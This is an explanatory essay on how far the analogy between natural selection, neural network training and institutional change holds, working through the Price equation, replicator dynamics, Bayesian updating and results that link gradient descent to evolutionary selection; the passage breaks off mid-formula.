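# Natural selection, neural network training and institutional change: how far the analogy holds

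## What is being compared with what?

In natural selection, some heritable traits become more common in a population and others rarer because their bearers survive and reproduce at different rates. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training makes repeated small corrections to those numbers so that the network comes to perform a task. Institutions, such as property law or a firm's working routines, change as people amend, copy or abandon them. All three processes can produce intricate results that work well although nobody planned them in full. For example, no engineer chose the individual numbers inside a language model, and few people who live under customary law could say who devised it.

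Writers have compared biological and social change since Darwin's time, and later added neural networks to the comparison. The neuroscientist Uri Hasson and his colleagues, for instance, call evolution a "blind fitting process" and see the same kind of fitting in artificial networks. How much such a comparison explains depends first on what each process consists of.

### Natural selection

The usual short statement of natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will change while all three conditions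 hold.

A drought on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, provides a well-measured case of natural selection. The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant were studying the island's medium ground finches, which eat seeds and pass their beak size on to their young. In 1977 many plants produced few seeds or none, and most of the seeds that remained were large and thick-husked, so only birds with large beaks could crack them. According to the Open University's *Natural selection in Darwin's finches*, the population fell from about 1,400 to a few hundred in just over two years. Before the drought, the average beak measured 9.2 mm from top to bottom. The survivors averaged 9.9 mm and the next generation about 9.7 mm, so the young inherited about 0.5 mm of the survivors' 0.7 mm difference from the old average.

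The change came from which finches died in the drought, not from beaks growing deeper in response to it. The genetic differences between the birds already existed. Enbody, Sendell-Price and colleagues (2023), in *Community-wide genome sequencing reveals 30 years of Darwin's finch evolution*, used the genomes of 3,955 finches from the island and found six places in the genome that account for 45% of the variation in this species' beak size.

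The advantage of large beaks was temporary. Heavy rain in 1983 favoured plants with small, soft seeds, and *Fluctuating selection* reports that beaks were back to roughly their original size within a few years. Another severe drought, in 2004–2005, favoured small beaks, unlike the first, because large ground finches were now competing for the food. *The search for beak genes in Darwin's finches*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of a genetic study by Lamichhaney and colleagues, reports that 37 of the 71 birds whose genes the team examined survived. The gene variant associated with small beaks had a frequency of 61% among the survivors and 37% among the dead. Fitness, the rate at which a variant reproduces or persists relative to its rivals, therefore depends on the environment and is not a measure of worth.

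Lewontin stressed how little his conditions require. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance would meet them as well as genetic inheritance. They do not require scarcity, since two strains of bacteria with plenty of food undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. They do not require organisms either. He cites experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of RNA's building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants. The original RNA and one of the mutants both doubled every minute, but when the mixture also contained a chemical that hinders copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant, which was resistant, took 2.0.

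The conditions are a good working guide but not an exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which two variants leave the same number of offspring on average, but one breeds twice as fast and so takes over. Some populations also meet the conditions without changing, because selection keeps several variants in stable proportions.

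Lewontin's list also leaves out where new variants come from, and this gap matters more for the comparison with networks and institutions. A notebook page, *Darwin Machines, Universal Darwinism* (1996), adds the missing condition that variations should arise independently of their fitness. Variation that meets this condition is called blind, while directed variation is biased towards success from the start by a gradient, foresight or learning. Selection can act on either kind, but when variation is directed, selection explains only part of the result.

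### Training a neural network

A neural network turns numbers that represent an input, such as a passage of text, into numbers that represent an answer by multiplying, adding and transforming them in many layers. The multipliers, which training adjusts, are called weights. They usually start out random, so the network's first outputs are nonsense.

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given the text "the cat sat on the", where the next word is "mat", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss, which measures its error, is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. A probability of 0.10 for "mat" gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.20 gives a lower, better loss of 1.61.

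An algorithm then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the researchers choose. With a slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.001, the weight goes down by 0.0005. All the weights change at once, and the cycle repeats with other data. Working through the whole data set before every step would take far too much computation, so each step uses a modest sample, called a batch, and the direction of the steps varies somewhat from one batch to the next. Practical systems use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same.

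One of the smaller experiments in *OptiSelect* (2026) trained a network with 124 million weights for 128,000 steps. Each step used 32,768 tokens (64 passages of 512), or about 4.2 billion over the run. The researchers chose the learning rate by trying a grid of values and keeping the best. Larger runs use larger batches. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), 10,000 steps on about 2.1 million tokens each took 2 days and 23 hours, roughly 26 seconds a step. The model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) has 400 billion weights, too many for anyone to set by hand, and uses 13 billion of them for any one token.

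Variation in neural network training is directed. Unlike a genetic mutation, each change to the weights is guided by a gradient, which is computed beforehand and gives the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient is only a guide near the current weights, and it doesn't explain why a change helps. The word "blind" is easy to misread here because it can mean either that variation is undirected or that a process has no model of why its adjustments work. If blind fitting means repeated adjustment to an environment or a data set by a process that has no such model, then training is blind fitting with directed variation.

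### Institutions

An institution is a lasting system of rules, norms or organised practice that structures how people deal with one another. One example is a rule that land passes undivided to the eldest child. It determines who may farm, sell or mortgage a field, and it binds people who had no part in making it. Another is a firm's routine, such as paying a supplier only after a second employee has matched the invoice to a delivery note. As employees leave, their replacements learn the routine from colleagues or a manual, perhaps without hearing of the fraud that prompted it.

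Anyone who describes institutional change in Darwinian terms has to say which parts of it correspond to which parts of biological evolution. Hodgson (2009), in *Learning From Early Attempts to Generalize Darwinian Principles to Social Evolution*, suggests that customs and routines could play the role of the gene, which is copied, and that firms and other cohesive organisations could play the role of the organism, which thrives or fails. Hodgson, an economist, advocates generalised Darwinism, the disputed thesis that variation, selection and inheritance explain social as well as biological evolution. He concedes that an adequate account of the units was still lacking when he wrote.

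Side by side, the three processes look like this:

| | Natural selection | Training a neural network | Institutional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Heritable traits among the members of a population | The weights of a single network, from one step to the next | Rules, customs and routines, between communities or firms and over time |
| What selects | Survival and breeding success in a given environment | The loss on each batch, acting through the gradient | Growth and failure of organisations, imitation, repeal, reform |
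| What carries over | The genes of those that reproduce | The adjusted weights | Statutes, records, habits, the instruction of newcomers |
| Length of a cycle | One generation: about a minute for RNA in a test tube, decades for elephants | One step: some 26 seconds in the larger run described above | No fixed length: a yearly review in a firm, centuries for some rules of law |
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody, unless a breeder does | The people who choose the loss and the data | In part nobody; in part legislators, judges, owners and managers |

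The table's second row makes the three processes look more alike than they are, because it puts things that work quite differently under one heading. A drought removes some birds and leaves others. A gradient step alters the single network being trained, without removing anything. Repeal is a decision by people who may have argued about the consequences beforehand.

Scholars have argued over the last row for a century. In 1924 the economist John R. Commons objected that social evolution involves artificial selection, the kind a pigeon breeder practises, rather than natural selection. Hodgson calls this a poor reason for dismissing Darwin, who never treated the two as mutually exclusive and used breeders' results to support his case for natural selection. Hodgson's reply is fair, but it shows only that selection can coexist with a chooser's purposes, not how much of the outcome each explains.

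### A short history of the idea

Darwin himself extended natural selection to society. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he wrote that the survival of favoured words in the struggle for existence "is natural selection", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) interprets this as more than a loose analogy. In 1872 the journalist Walter Bagehot applied selection and inheritance to ideas and political institutions in *Physics and Politics*, but emphasized struggle between nations. The psychologist William James wrote in 1880 of a "remarkable parallel" between social evolution and Darwin's, but then discussed mainly the ideas in individuals' heads.

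Hodgson finds the same weakness in most of this early work: the writers never identified a social thing that underwent selection. If one tribe prospers because its members are hardier, the selection of individuals fully explains its success and the word "social" adds nothing. The philosopher David Ritchie and the economist Thorstein Veblen independently overcame this weakness in the 1890s. Ritchie pointed out that a custom can perish while the people who practised it live on, and that it can pass to another people and outlive its originators. He also noticed that one person may belong to several institutions at once, so selection among them can pull in conflicting directions, a complication that organisms do not face. Veblen wrote in 1899 of a "natural selection of institutions". Albert Keller, an American sociologist, went furthest, declaring in 1915 that social selection was selection "and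 not merely like it".

After the First World War the idea dropped out of social science. Racists and nationalists had made "survival of the fittest" a slogan, and many intellectuals believed in eugenics. In reaction, a growing number of English-speaking scholars rejected any link between biology and social thought.

The psychologist Donald Campbell was the best-known reviver of the comparison. In 1960 he described creative thought as blind variation and selective retention, in which the mind produces trial ideas without knowing which will succeed and keeps the few that pass some test. He changed the comparison in 1965, when he applied the scheme to society and argued that social evolution should be modelled on a more general process, "for which organic evolution is but one instance", rather than on the evolution of organisms. In 1983 the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the name "Universal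 Darwinism" for an argument that life anywhere in the universe would have to evolve by Darwin's mechanism, because the known alternatives could not account for adaptation. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett presented selection as an algorithm, a procedure that yields its result whatever material carries it out.

### Metaphor, form and cause

Someone who says that institutions evolve, or that training resembles evolution, may be making a claim of any of three strengths.

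The analogy may be a loose metaphor, which can justify asking a question but gives no reason to expect the same answer. For example, someone who has seen finches evolve in a different direction when the weather changes may ask whether a firm's routines do the same when its market changes. Even Ritchie, who believed in the selection of institutions, repeatedly warned against using biological words casually for social matters.

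A stronger claim is that the two processes share a mathematical form, meaning that the same equations describe both, with the variables standing for different things. Anything that follows from the equations alone then holds for both. In Lewontin's example, if one kind of pollen fertilises *m* times as many ovules as its rival, the rival's frequency, once it is rare, shrinks to about 1/*m*ᵗ of what it was after *t* generations. For one pair of pollen types in the evening primrose, *m* is 2.7, and the inferior type falls to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations. Similarly, if one billing routine spreads among firms 2.7 times as fast each year as another, the slower one falls to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 years. The equation does not show why *m* is 2.7 or whether it will still be 2.7 next year.

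The strongest claim is that the same causal process is at work. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that matching numbers are not enough to establish this, because variants can reproduce at different rates even if the differences between them are not responsible. A storm that killed finches at random might by luck have spared those with large beaks and produced the same averages as in 1977, but there would be no reason to expect a second storm to do the same. If selection is the cause, one can predict what an intervention will do. If small seeds become plentiful again, the trend should reverse, as it did after 1983. Likewise, protecting firms from bankruptcy should stop the spread of an invoicing routine if it spread because firms without it went bankrupt, but should make little difference if it spread because managers read about it and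 approved.

Researchers who study culture make finer distinctions. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), whose scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, sort explanations of cultural change into four grades, each narrower than the last. The first merely tracks how the frequencies of cultural traits change. The second derives each distribution of traits from the one just before it. The third appeals to a cultural form of natural selection, and the fourth also requires that ideas or tools make copies of themselves much as genes do. Few researchers outside the study of memes (Dawkins's name for units of culture that replicate) hold that such copying is widespread, and most current work needs only the first grade.

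Lewontin's work illustrates the difference between form and cause. In 1970 he counted cultural inheritance among the mechanisms that would satisfy his conditions for natural selection. In 1999 he and the historian Joseph Fracchia denied that culture contains any analogue of biological reproduction and natural selection. The two statements are consistent because the 1970 one is about what follows wherever the conditions hold, while the 1999 one denies that human culture meets them.

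## What arithmetic do selection and learning share?

The most general candidate for a mathematical form shared by selection and learning is an equation that George Price published in 1970. It splits any change in the average of a measurable trait, such as the depth of finches' beaks, into a part due to selection and a part due to change within the units being selected.

### The Price equation

In a population with several variants, variant i makes up a share qᵢ and has a trait value zᵢ. Its relative fitness wᵢ is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness. After one round of selection, its share is wᵢqᵢ, so a variant with wᵢ = 2 doubles its share. Offspring of variant i may differ from their parents in the trait by an average of Δzᵢ.

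Before the round, the average trait was Σ qᵢzᵢ, where Σ means a sum over all the variants. Afterwards it is Σ wᵢqᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the old average from the new one and sorting the pieces gives

change in mean = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The first sum is the average of w × z minus the average of z. Because w averages exactly 1, this difference is the covariance of w and z, the usual measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The second sum is the average of Δz, with each variant counted in proportion to its relative fitness. With E for an average over the original population, the result is the Price equation:

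change in mean = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. E(w Δz) is the transmission term, which covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring caused by, for example, mutation or imperfect inheritance.

For the finches of 1977, the selection term is the survivors' extra 0.7 mm of beak depth, assuming all survivors bred equally. The transmission term is the 0.2 mm lost in the next generation.

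Throughout, we will use a smaller example with made-up numbers, in which the trait is fitness itself and offspring are exact copies of their parents.

| Variant | Share before | Trait and fitness | Relative fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 1.18 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 1.76 | 0.35 |

The mean before selection is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.70. With the new shares it is about 2.06. The transmission term is zero, so the covariance must equal the whole gain of about 0.36. Relative fitness is the trait divided by 1.7, so its covariance with the trait is the trait's variance divided by 1.7, or 0.61/1.7 ≈ 0.36.

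If the fitness values stay the same, the mean rises to 2.37 in the next round and 2.59 in the one after. Ten rounds from the start, C makes up 97% of the population and the mean is 2.97. The gains shrink because selection reduces the variation it depends on.

### The same numbers as learning

The rule that produced the last column of the table is the replicator equation in its step-by-step form:

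new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

In the continuous-time version, a variant's share grows at a rate equal to that share multiplied by the amount by which the variant's fitness exceeds the average.

Statisticians call the same rule Bayes' rule and use it to revise the probabilities of competing hypotheses in the light of evidence. Suppose someone has drawn a ball from one of three bags, in which 10%, 20% and 30% of the balls are red. Before seeing the ball, an observer gives the bags prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ball is red. The observer multiplies each prior by the likelihood, meaning the probability of drawing a red ball from that bag, and divides each product by the total of all three so that the results add up to one. The revised probabilities are 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35, the same as the new shares in the table, because the likelihoods are in the same ratio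 as the fitness values.

Here the replicator equation itself performs the Bayesian update, with the population's shares serving as the probabilities, so the match implies nothing about what animals believe. In some evolutionary models the players do use Bayes' rule to work out each other's strategies, but *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) distinguishes those models from this case.

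The match also has limits. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, described Bayesian updating as selection without variation in a fluctuating environment. Each new observation changes the likelihoods, as each new season may change which beaks do well, but updating adds no new hypotheses. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, however well it fits the data, as replication alone cannot produce a missing variant.

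Bayesian updating is also narrower than the replicator equation. In *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), Harper pointed out that a variant's fitness may depend on the make-up of the population, while the likelihood of a red ball from bag C does not depend on how probable anyone thinks bag A is. A guarantee proved for Bayesian updating therefore may not hold for populations whose members affect one another's fitness.

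Computer scientists arrived at almost the same rule by a third route. The multiplicative weights algorithm is a method for someone who must choose repeatedly among several options, such as forecasters to trust, without knowing which will do best. It gives every option a weight and updates the weights after each round:

new weight = old weight × (1 + η × payoff) ÷ total

The total is the sum of all the updated weights, and η sets how strongly the latest payoffs change the weights. With the example's starting shares and payoffs and η = 0.1, the weights move only from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.47, 0.31 and 0.22. As η grows, the 1 in the formula matters less. *Making the most of potential* notes that in the limit the formula becomes exactly the replicator equation.

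If η is small enough, the slower version's average payoff over many rounds comes close to that of the best single option, even if payoffs change from round to round. Computer scientists call the shortfall regret. A population that follows the replicator equation with large differences in fitness has no such general guarantee, because one bad season can almost wipe out the variant that would have done best over a century.

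### Sex as a game between genes

In organisms that reproduce without sex, each offspring inherits a whole genome from one parent, so the example above applies directly to genomes. Sexual reproduction breaks up and recombines genomes in every generation, so a successful combination of genes may not survive intact. *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) found the multiplicative weights algorithm in sexual reproduction too, at the level of single genes.

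They treated each gene as a player in a repeated game. The gene's variants, or alleles, are the player's possible moves, and an allele's frequency in the population is the probability of that move. All the players receive the same payoff, which depends on the fitness of the organism they make up together. An allele then becomes more or less common according to its average performance across the combinations of alleles in which it appears.

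*On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) illustrates the step with a two-gene example. One allele of the first gene gives a fitness of 1.5 when paired with one allele of the second gene, which has a frequency of 40%, and 1.2 when paired with the other, which has a frequency of 60%. Its average fitness is therefore 1.32, compared with 1.005 for the population, so its frequency rises from 25% to 25% × 1.32/1.005, or about 33%.

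An earlier preprint by the same four researchers, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), calls this average performance "mixability". It explains that selection favours the best single combination of alleles when reproduction is asexual, but favours alleles that work well with a broad range of other alleles when reproduction is sexual.

The 2014 result requires weak selection, meaning that all fitness values lie between 1 − s and 1 + s for a very small s. In the algorithm, s takes the place of η, so weak selection corresponds to learning in small steps. The preprint's model also assumes an infinite population, random mating and no mutation. It treats the genes as statistically independent, so knowing an organism's allele at one gene doesn't help predict its alleles at the others.

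Meir and Parkes showed that the independence assumption conflicts with the model's own dynamics, because even weak selection can make the genes highly correlated. They fixed the result by rewriting the algorithm for correlated players, which makes the match exact for any strength of selection and any rate of recombination.

Chastain and colleagues wrote that the algorithm maximises a trade-off between cumulative performance and entropy, a measure of how evenly the population is spread over different alleles. They suggested that this might help explain why evolution preserves diversity. Meir and Parkes disputed this interpretation, arguing that the supposed maximum follows whenever the process converges, whichever equilibrium it reaches. It is therefore not evidence that sex has a special benefit. Christos Papadimitriou, one of Chastain's colleagues on the paper, believed that sex exists partly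 to carry out the algorithm, but Quanta Magazine (2014) reported that he had not proved it. In *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science*, a commentary published with the paper, Barton, Novak and Paixão wrote that whether the match explains the success of natural selection or that of the algorithm "depends on one's perspective".

### When mean fitness has to rise

In the three-variant example, the gain in mean fitness equalled the variance in fitness divided by the mean. This is a simple form of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930:

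gain in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls. It stops rising when all the remaining variants are equally fit. Under the theorem, selection therefore ends with the best of the variants present at the start, which may not be the best possible one.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) derives this form from the Price equation by using fitness as the trait. The derivation needs two conditions, and both can easily fail.

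One assumption is that there is no mutation, so the transmission term is zero. Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. If copying errors reduce the fitness of the offspring in the example by 0.4 on average, the transmission term is −0.4. This outweighs the gain of 0.36 from selection, so the mean falls from 1.70 to 1.66.

The other condition is that each variant's fitness stays constant. Suppose the environment changes after one round and the fitness values of A, B and C become 3, 2 and 1. The new population then has a mean fitness of 1.94, whereas the original population, with its larger share of A, would have had 2.30. Selection has made the population worse suited to the new conditions, much as the finches' deep beaks became a handicap when small seeds returned.

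Sexual reproduction limits the theorem further. Meir and Parkes note that it holds when a single gene determines fitness but not, in general, when several genes jointly do, because recombination can break up the gene combinations that selection has just favoured.

### Frank's force-metric-bias law

The rules so far describe shares of a population, or weights spread over a list of options. A neural network in training is a single list of weights, with no rivals whose shares could change. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank tried to bring both cases under one formula. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

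Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of numbers, either the average traits of a population or the weights of a network, and Δθ is its change in one step. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each number. The metric M rescales the force, so the same slope can lead to a large step in one direction and a small one in another. The bias b covers changes that do not come directly from the force, and ξ is random noise that averages to zero.

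The term Mf comes from the selection term of the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and a trait. This covariance equals the trait's variance, M, multiplied by f, the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.61 and relative fitness rises by 0.588 for each unit of the trait, which gives the same gain of 0.36 as before. If M or f is zero, selection doesn't change the trait's average. With several traits, M becomes a table of variances and covariances, so selection for deeper beaks also makes beaks longer if deep beaks tend to be long. The transmission term becomes b, and Frank then adds ξ.

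To get from a population to a network, he imagines variants that cluster ever more tightly around their mean. In the limit, the best-fitting slope becomes the gradient at a single point. But the variance shrinks to zero, so M has to come from another source, which in an algorithm is the designer.

Three training methods show how much this choice matters. For the earlier weight with a slope of 0.5, plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001 lowers the weight by 0.0005. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which measures how fast the slope itself changes. With a curvature of 2, it lowers the weight by 0.25. If the loss curve is an exact parabola, this single step reaches the bottom. Adam, which is widely used for neural networks, divides the slope by the typical size of recent slopes. At the same learning rate as gradient descent, its step is about 0.001 whether the slope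 has held steady at 0.5 or at 0.005. Adam also has momentum, so part of each step continues in the direction of earlier ones.

| | Metric M | Force f | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of the traits | Slope of relative fitness on the traits | Changes between parent and offspring | Chance in survival and breeding |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Gradient | None | None |
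| Stochastic gradient descent | The learning rate, the same for every weight | Gradient | None | Sampling error of the batch |
| Adam | The learning rate divided by the size of recent gradients, separately for each weight | Gradient | Momentum | Sampling error of the batch |

The force is the gradient of performance, which points in the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary kind, computes each update from a batch of training data.

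Frank treats how a process obtains its metric, M, as a primary difference between algorithms. In a living population, M is whatever variation the population's history has left, and strong selection reduces it. An algorithm's designer can prevent that reduction. CMA-ES, one method Frank discusses, tests a range of parameter settings and shifts the range towards the better ones, but is designed to keep it wide enough for the search to continue.

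Frank also shows that selection raises mean fitness at least as much as any other shift in the population of the same size would. He measures the size of a shift by squaring the change in each variant's share, dividing by the old share and adding up the results. For the example this gives 0.21, which is also the proportional rise in mean fitness (0.36/1.70). The result holds for a single round with given variants and fitness values, and does not establish where a long series of rounds will lead.

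### Does an identity explain anything?

The Price equation follows from the definition of an average and therefore holds for every change in every population, whatever the cause. It would give the same covariance for the drought and for a storm that happened to spare the deep-beaked finches, so the covariance alone does not show whether selection or luck caused the change.

The Price equation does not predict anything by itself. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies it to a change in the entropy of songs from one cultural generation to the next. The selection term reflects which singers had more influence, and the transmission term reflects how people's songs differed from those of the singers who influenced them. Neither term can be calculated until both generations of songs are known, and the terms may be different for the next generation. Biologists call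 this limitation dynamical insufficiency. The article sets out this objection fully but rejects the conclusion that the equation is useless.

*The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* cites a letter of August 1973 in which Price told the biologist William Hamilton that his own equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate the pressure of selection from the properties of the population. Splitting the covariance into M and f separates them only partly, because the best-fitting slope also depends on which variants are present.

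Frank's law has the same problem to a greater degree, because b and ξ can absorb any change that Mf doesn't account for. A program that altered a network's weights at random would fit the formula, with f at zero and every change in the noise term. Fitting the law is therefore no evidence that a process learns. Frank himself calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and says that it is not an empirical hypothesis. He values it for organizing methods that different fields developed separately.

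Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, accepts that the unification is genuine but calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". The law sorts the parts of an optimisation method into four categories, but it does not specify what kind of reproduction, mortality or fitness landscape would make a population behave that way, or whether any could. His clearest example is the noise term, which Frank adds to complete the formula rather than deriving it from the chance events that make real populations drift. Adam also fits the four categories, but Grimmer finds that its momentum term must be altered before the method can count as a faithful simulation of evolution, for which he offers his own derivation.

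Grimmer's criticism is right about the general law, but how far it applies to other equations in this family depends largely on where the fitness values come from. The replicator equation is true by definition if someone calculates fitness from the shares observed before and after. It becomes a prediction that can fail if the fitness values are known beforehand. For example, the forecast of 97% for variant C after ten rounds would be wrong if C's fitness fell as C became common. Bayesian updating and multiplicative weights belong with this second case because the likelihoods and payoffs come from outside the rule. Their guarantees, such as low regret, are definite claims, but they hold only when their conditions are met.

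A causal reading of the Price equation also needs support from outside the equation, and *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes how several researchers have provided it with formal methods for reasoning about interventions. The selection term is then the change that would have occurred if the shares had shifted while the trait values stayed the same. For the finches, this reading requires evidence that deep beaks helped birds survive, for instance from the hardness of the remaining seeds.

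The Price equation is useful mainly as a way of accounting for change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, argues that its main value lies in providing a general theory of selection, not in predicting evolutionary change. Anyone who uses it to credit a result to selection must count changes within the units separately. If the average productivity of an industry rises, for example, productive firms may have grown at the expense of others, or every firm may have improved while keeping its market share. The average can rise by the same amount in both cases, but only the first is selection among firms.

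## Is training a neural network a form of natural selection?

Three results go further than Frank's law by linking gradient descent to specific processes of selection. Each starts from blind variation (small random changes to a list of numbers) and shows how selection among them can produce the directed steps of gradient descent. The results differ in the kind of selection they assume and in how closely it resembles anything in biology.

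### Random changes to a single network

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied the simplest case, a single network without rivals. At each step, a program adds a small random number to every weight and measures the loss again. It keeps the change if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old weights. Physicists use this rule to simulate particles at a given temperature. At low temperatures, β is high and the program rejects almost every change that raises the loss.

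The weights in this procedure tend to drift down the gradient of the loss, even though the program never calculates it. Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.5 with respect to a weight, β is 10, and each change moves the weight up or down by 0.01. A downward move reduces the loss by 0.005, so the program always accepts it. An upward move raises the loss by 0.005, and the program accepts it with a probability of about 0.951. If both moves are equally likely, the weight falls by about 0.00024 per step on average. If the slope were twice as steep, the program would reject about twice as many upward moves, and the average fall would roughly double.

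For normally distributed changes with standard deviation σ, the general result is

average change in a weight = −(βσ²/2) × slope

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In the example, the average step is a fall of 0.00025, while the random movement around that average is about 0.01, forty times as large. A single run therefore wanders a lot, and only the average of many runs from the same starting weights follows gradient descent closely. If the program never accepts a rise in the loss, the average step still points down the gradient, but it is the same length on gentle slopes as on steep ones.

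The match with gradient descent is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small random changes. The proof also treats the loss as a fixed function of the weights, whereas in ordinary training it varies from batch to batch. Whitelam and his colleagues tested the result on small networks that had to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 runs stayed close to gradient descent in a network with 90 weights, as did the average of 100 runs in a deeper network with 7,489 weights. With larger random changes, the average no longer matched gradient descent. Even when it did match, the method took a lot of computation. In the 90-weight test, ten random changes were equivalent to one gradient step, so 1,000 runs needed 10,000 measurements of the loss to do what gradient descent did in one step.

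Grimmer accepts the mathematics but calls the result "scientifically inert" for biologists, because population genetics has nothing that corresponds to the temperature. Engineers usually reduce the learning rate during training, which in this scheme would require the temperature or the mutation rate to change on a schedule that nothing in nature would set. The 1,000 runs also do not compete with one another, so their average is not the average of a population in which successful variants count for more.

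Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, started from population genetics. In the model they used, selection is strong and mutations are so rare that each one has time to spread through the whole population before the next arrives. The population therefore changes one mutation at a time, and a single list of numbers is enough to describe it. Their algorithm tries random changes of limited size, measures each one separately and keeps the best.

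They proved that the chosen change converges on average to the gradient step as the number of trials grows without limit and the permitted size of the change shrinks. Close to any point, a smooth fitness landscape looks like a tilted plane, so the highest point within a short distance lies straight uphill. With more trials, the best one comes closer to that point. The proof requires a smooth landscape with a nonzero slope, and it does not establish how many trials a real network would need.

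### A lineage as a learning algorithm

Grimmer's own model is the most biological of the three. It describes a large asexual population in which each genotype is a list of continuous numbers, like the weights of a network. Mutation adds normally distributed noise of the same size in every direction, with no bias towards fitter genotypes. Fitness depends on the genotype and the environment, which may change between generations, but not on which other genotypes are present.

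Within this population he follows one lineage, whose genotypes cluster around a mean with variance V. If the cluster is small compared with the bends in the fitness landscape, then after one generation

new mean = old mean + V × slope of log fitness

new variance = V + μ²

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds. The lineage's variance does the job of the learning rate, because selection can move the mean further when the members differ more. A lineage that starts with one individual has no variance, so selection cannot move its mean at all in the first generation. Mutation then raises the variance to μ², 2μ² and 3μ² in the following generations, and on a steady slope the mean climbs faster each time.

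Sooner or later the cluster becomes too wide for these equations. Grimmer then narrows his attention to a randomly chosen part of it, and this introduces noise. He compares the step to dividing a crowd of people into groups of similar height. The less the heights vary within each group, the more the group averages differ from one another, so a random choice of group brings in more chance. The same arithmetic fixes how much random drift the lineage must show:

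noise variance = μ² − (new variance − old variance)

For example, if mutation contributes 0.0001 and the learning rate falls from 0.0010 to 0.0008, the noise must have a variance of 0.0003, compared with 0.0001 at a constant learning rate. The learning rate can't rise by more than 0.0001 in one generation, because the noise variance would then be negative.

With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent simulates one lineage. Many simulations, each weighted by its lineage's accumulated fitness, together reproduce the evolution of the whole population. The result extends to approximations of Newton's method if V becomes a table of variances and covariances. Loss corresponds to the negative logarithm of fitness, so for a language model that predicts a single token, fitness is the probability it gave to the right token. If the right token is "mat", a network that gives it a probability of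 0.20 is twice as fit as one that gives it 0.10.

Adam does not fit because its momentum keeps the weights moving even where the gradient is zero. A population on a flat part of a fitness landscape is not under selection and can only drift. In Grimmer's altered version, past gradients increase the lineage's variance along the direction of earlier progress, which strengthens selection in that direction only when there is a current gradient. He also had to make the scale of each step depend only on earlier gradients, because the lineage's variance must already be set when selection acts. Both versions passed a standard test in which the program has to follow a narrow, curved ridge to a peak, but the test has only two dimensions, so it is weak evidence of how the altered version would train a large network.

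Grimmer's result does not show that ordinary training is a form of evolution. Ordinary training lacks the noise that his relation requires, and its random batches correspond to a changing environment in his model rather than to drift. His simulations also calculate the slope directly, without creating the variants whose births and deaths would produce it in nature.

His model does, however, narrow the gap between blind and directed variation. Mutation is blind in every individual, but selection moves the lineage's mean in a definite direction, which under his assumptions is the direction a gradient would give. A gradient step can therefore stand in for the combined effect of many blind trials. The number of trials it replaces affects how much computation it saves.

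### The price of blindness

Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within an angle α of the gradient, where n is the number of weights:

chance = ½ I(sin²α; (n−1)/2, ½)

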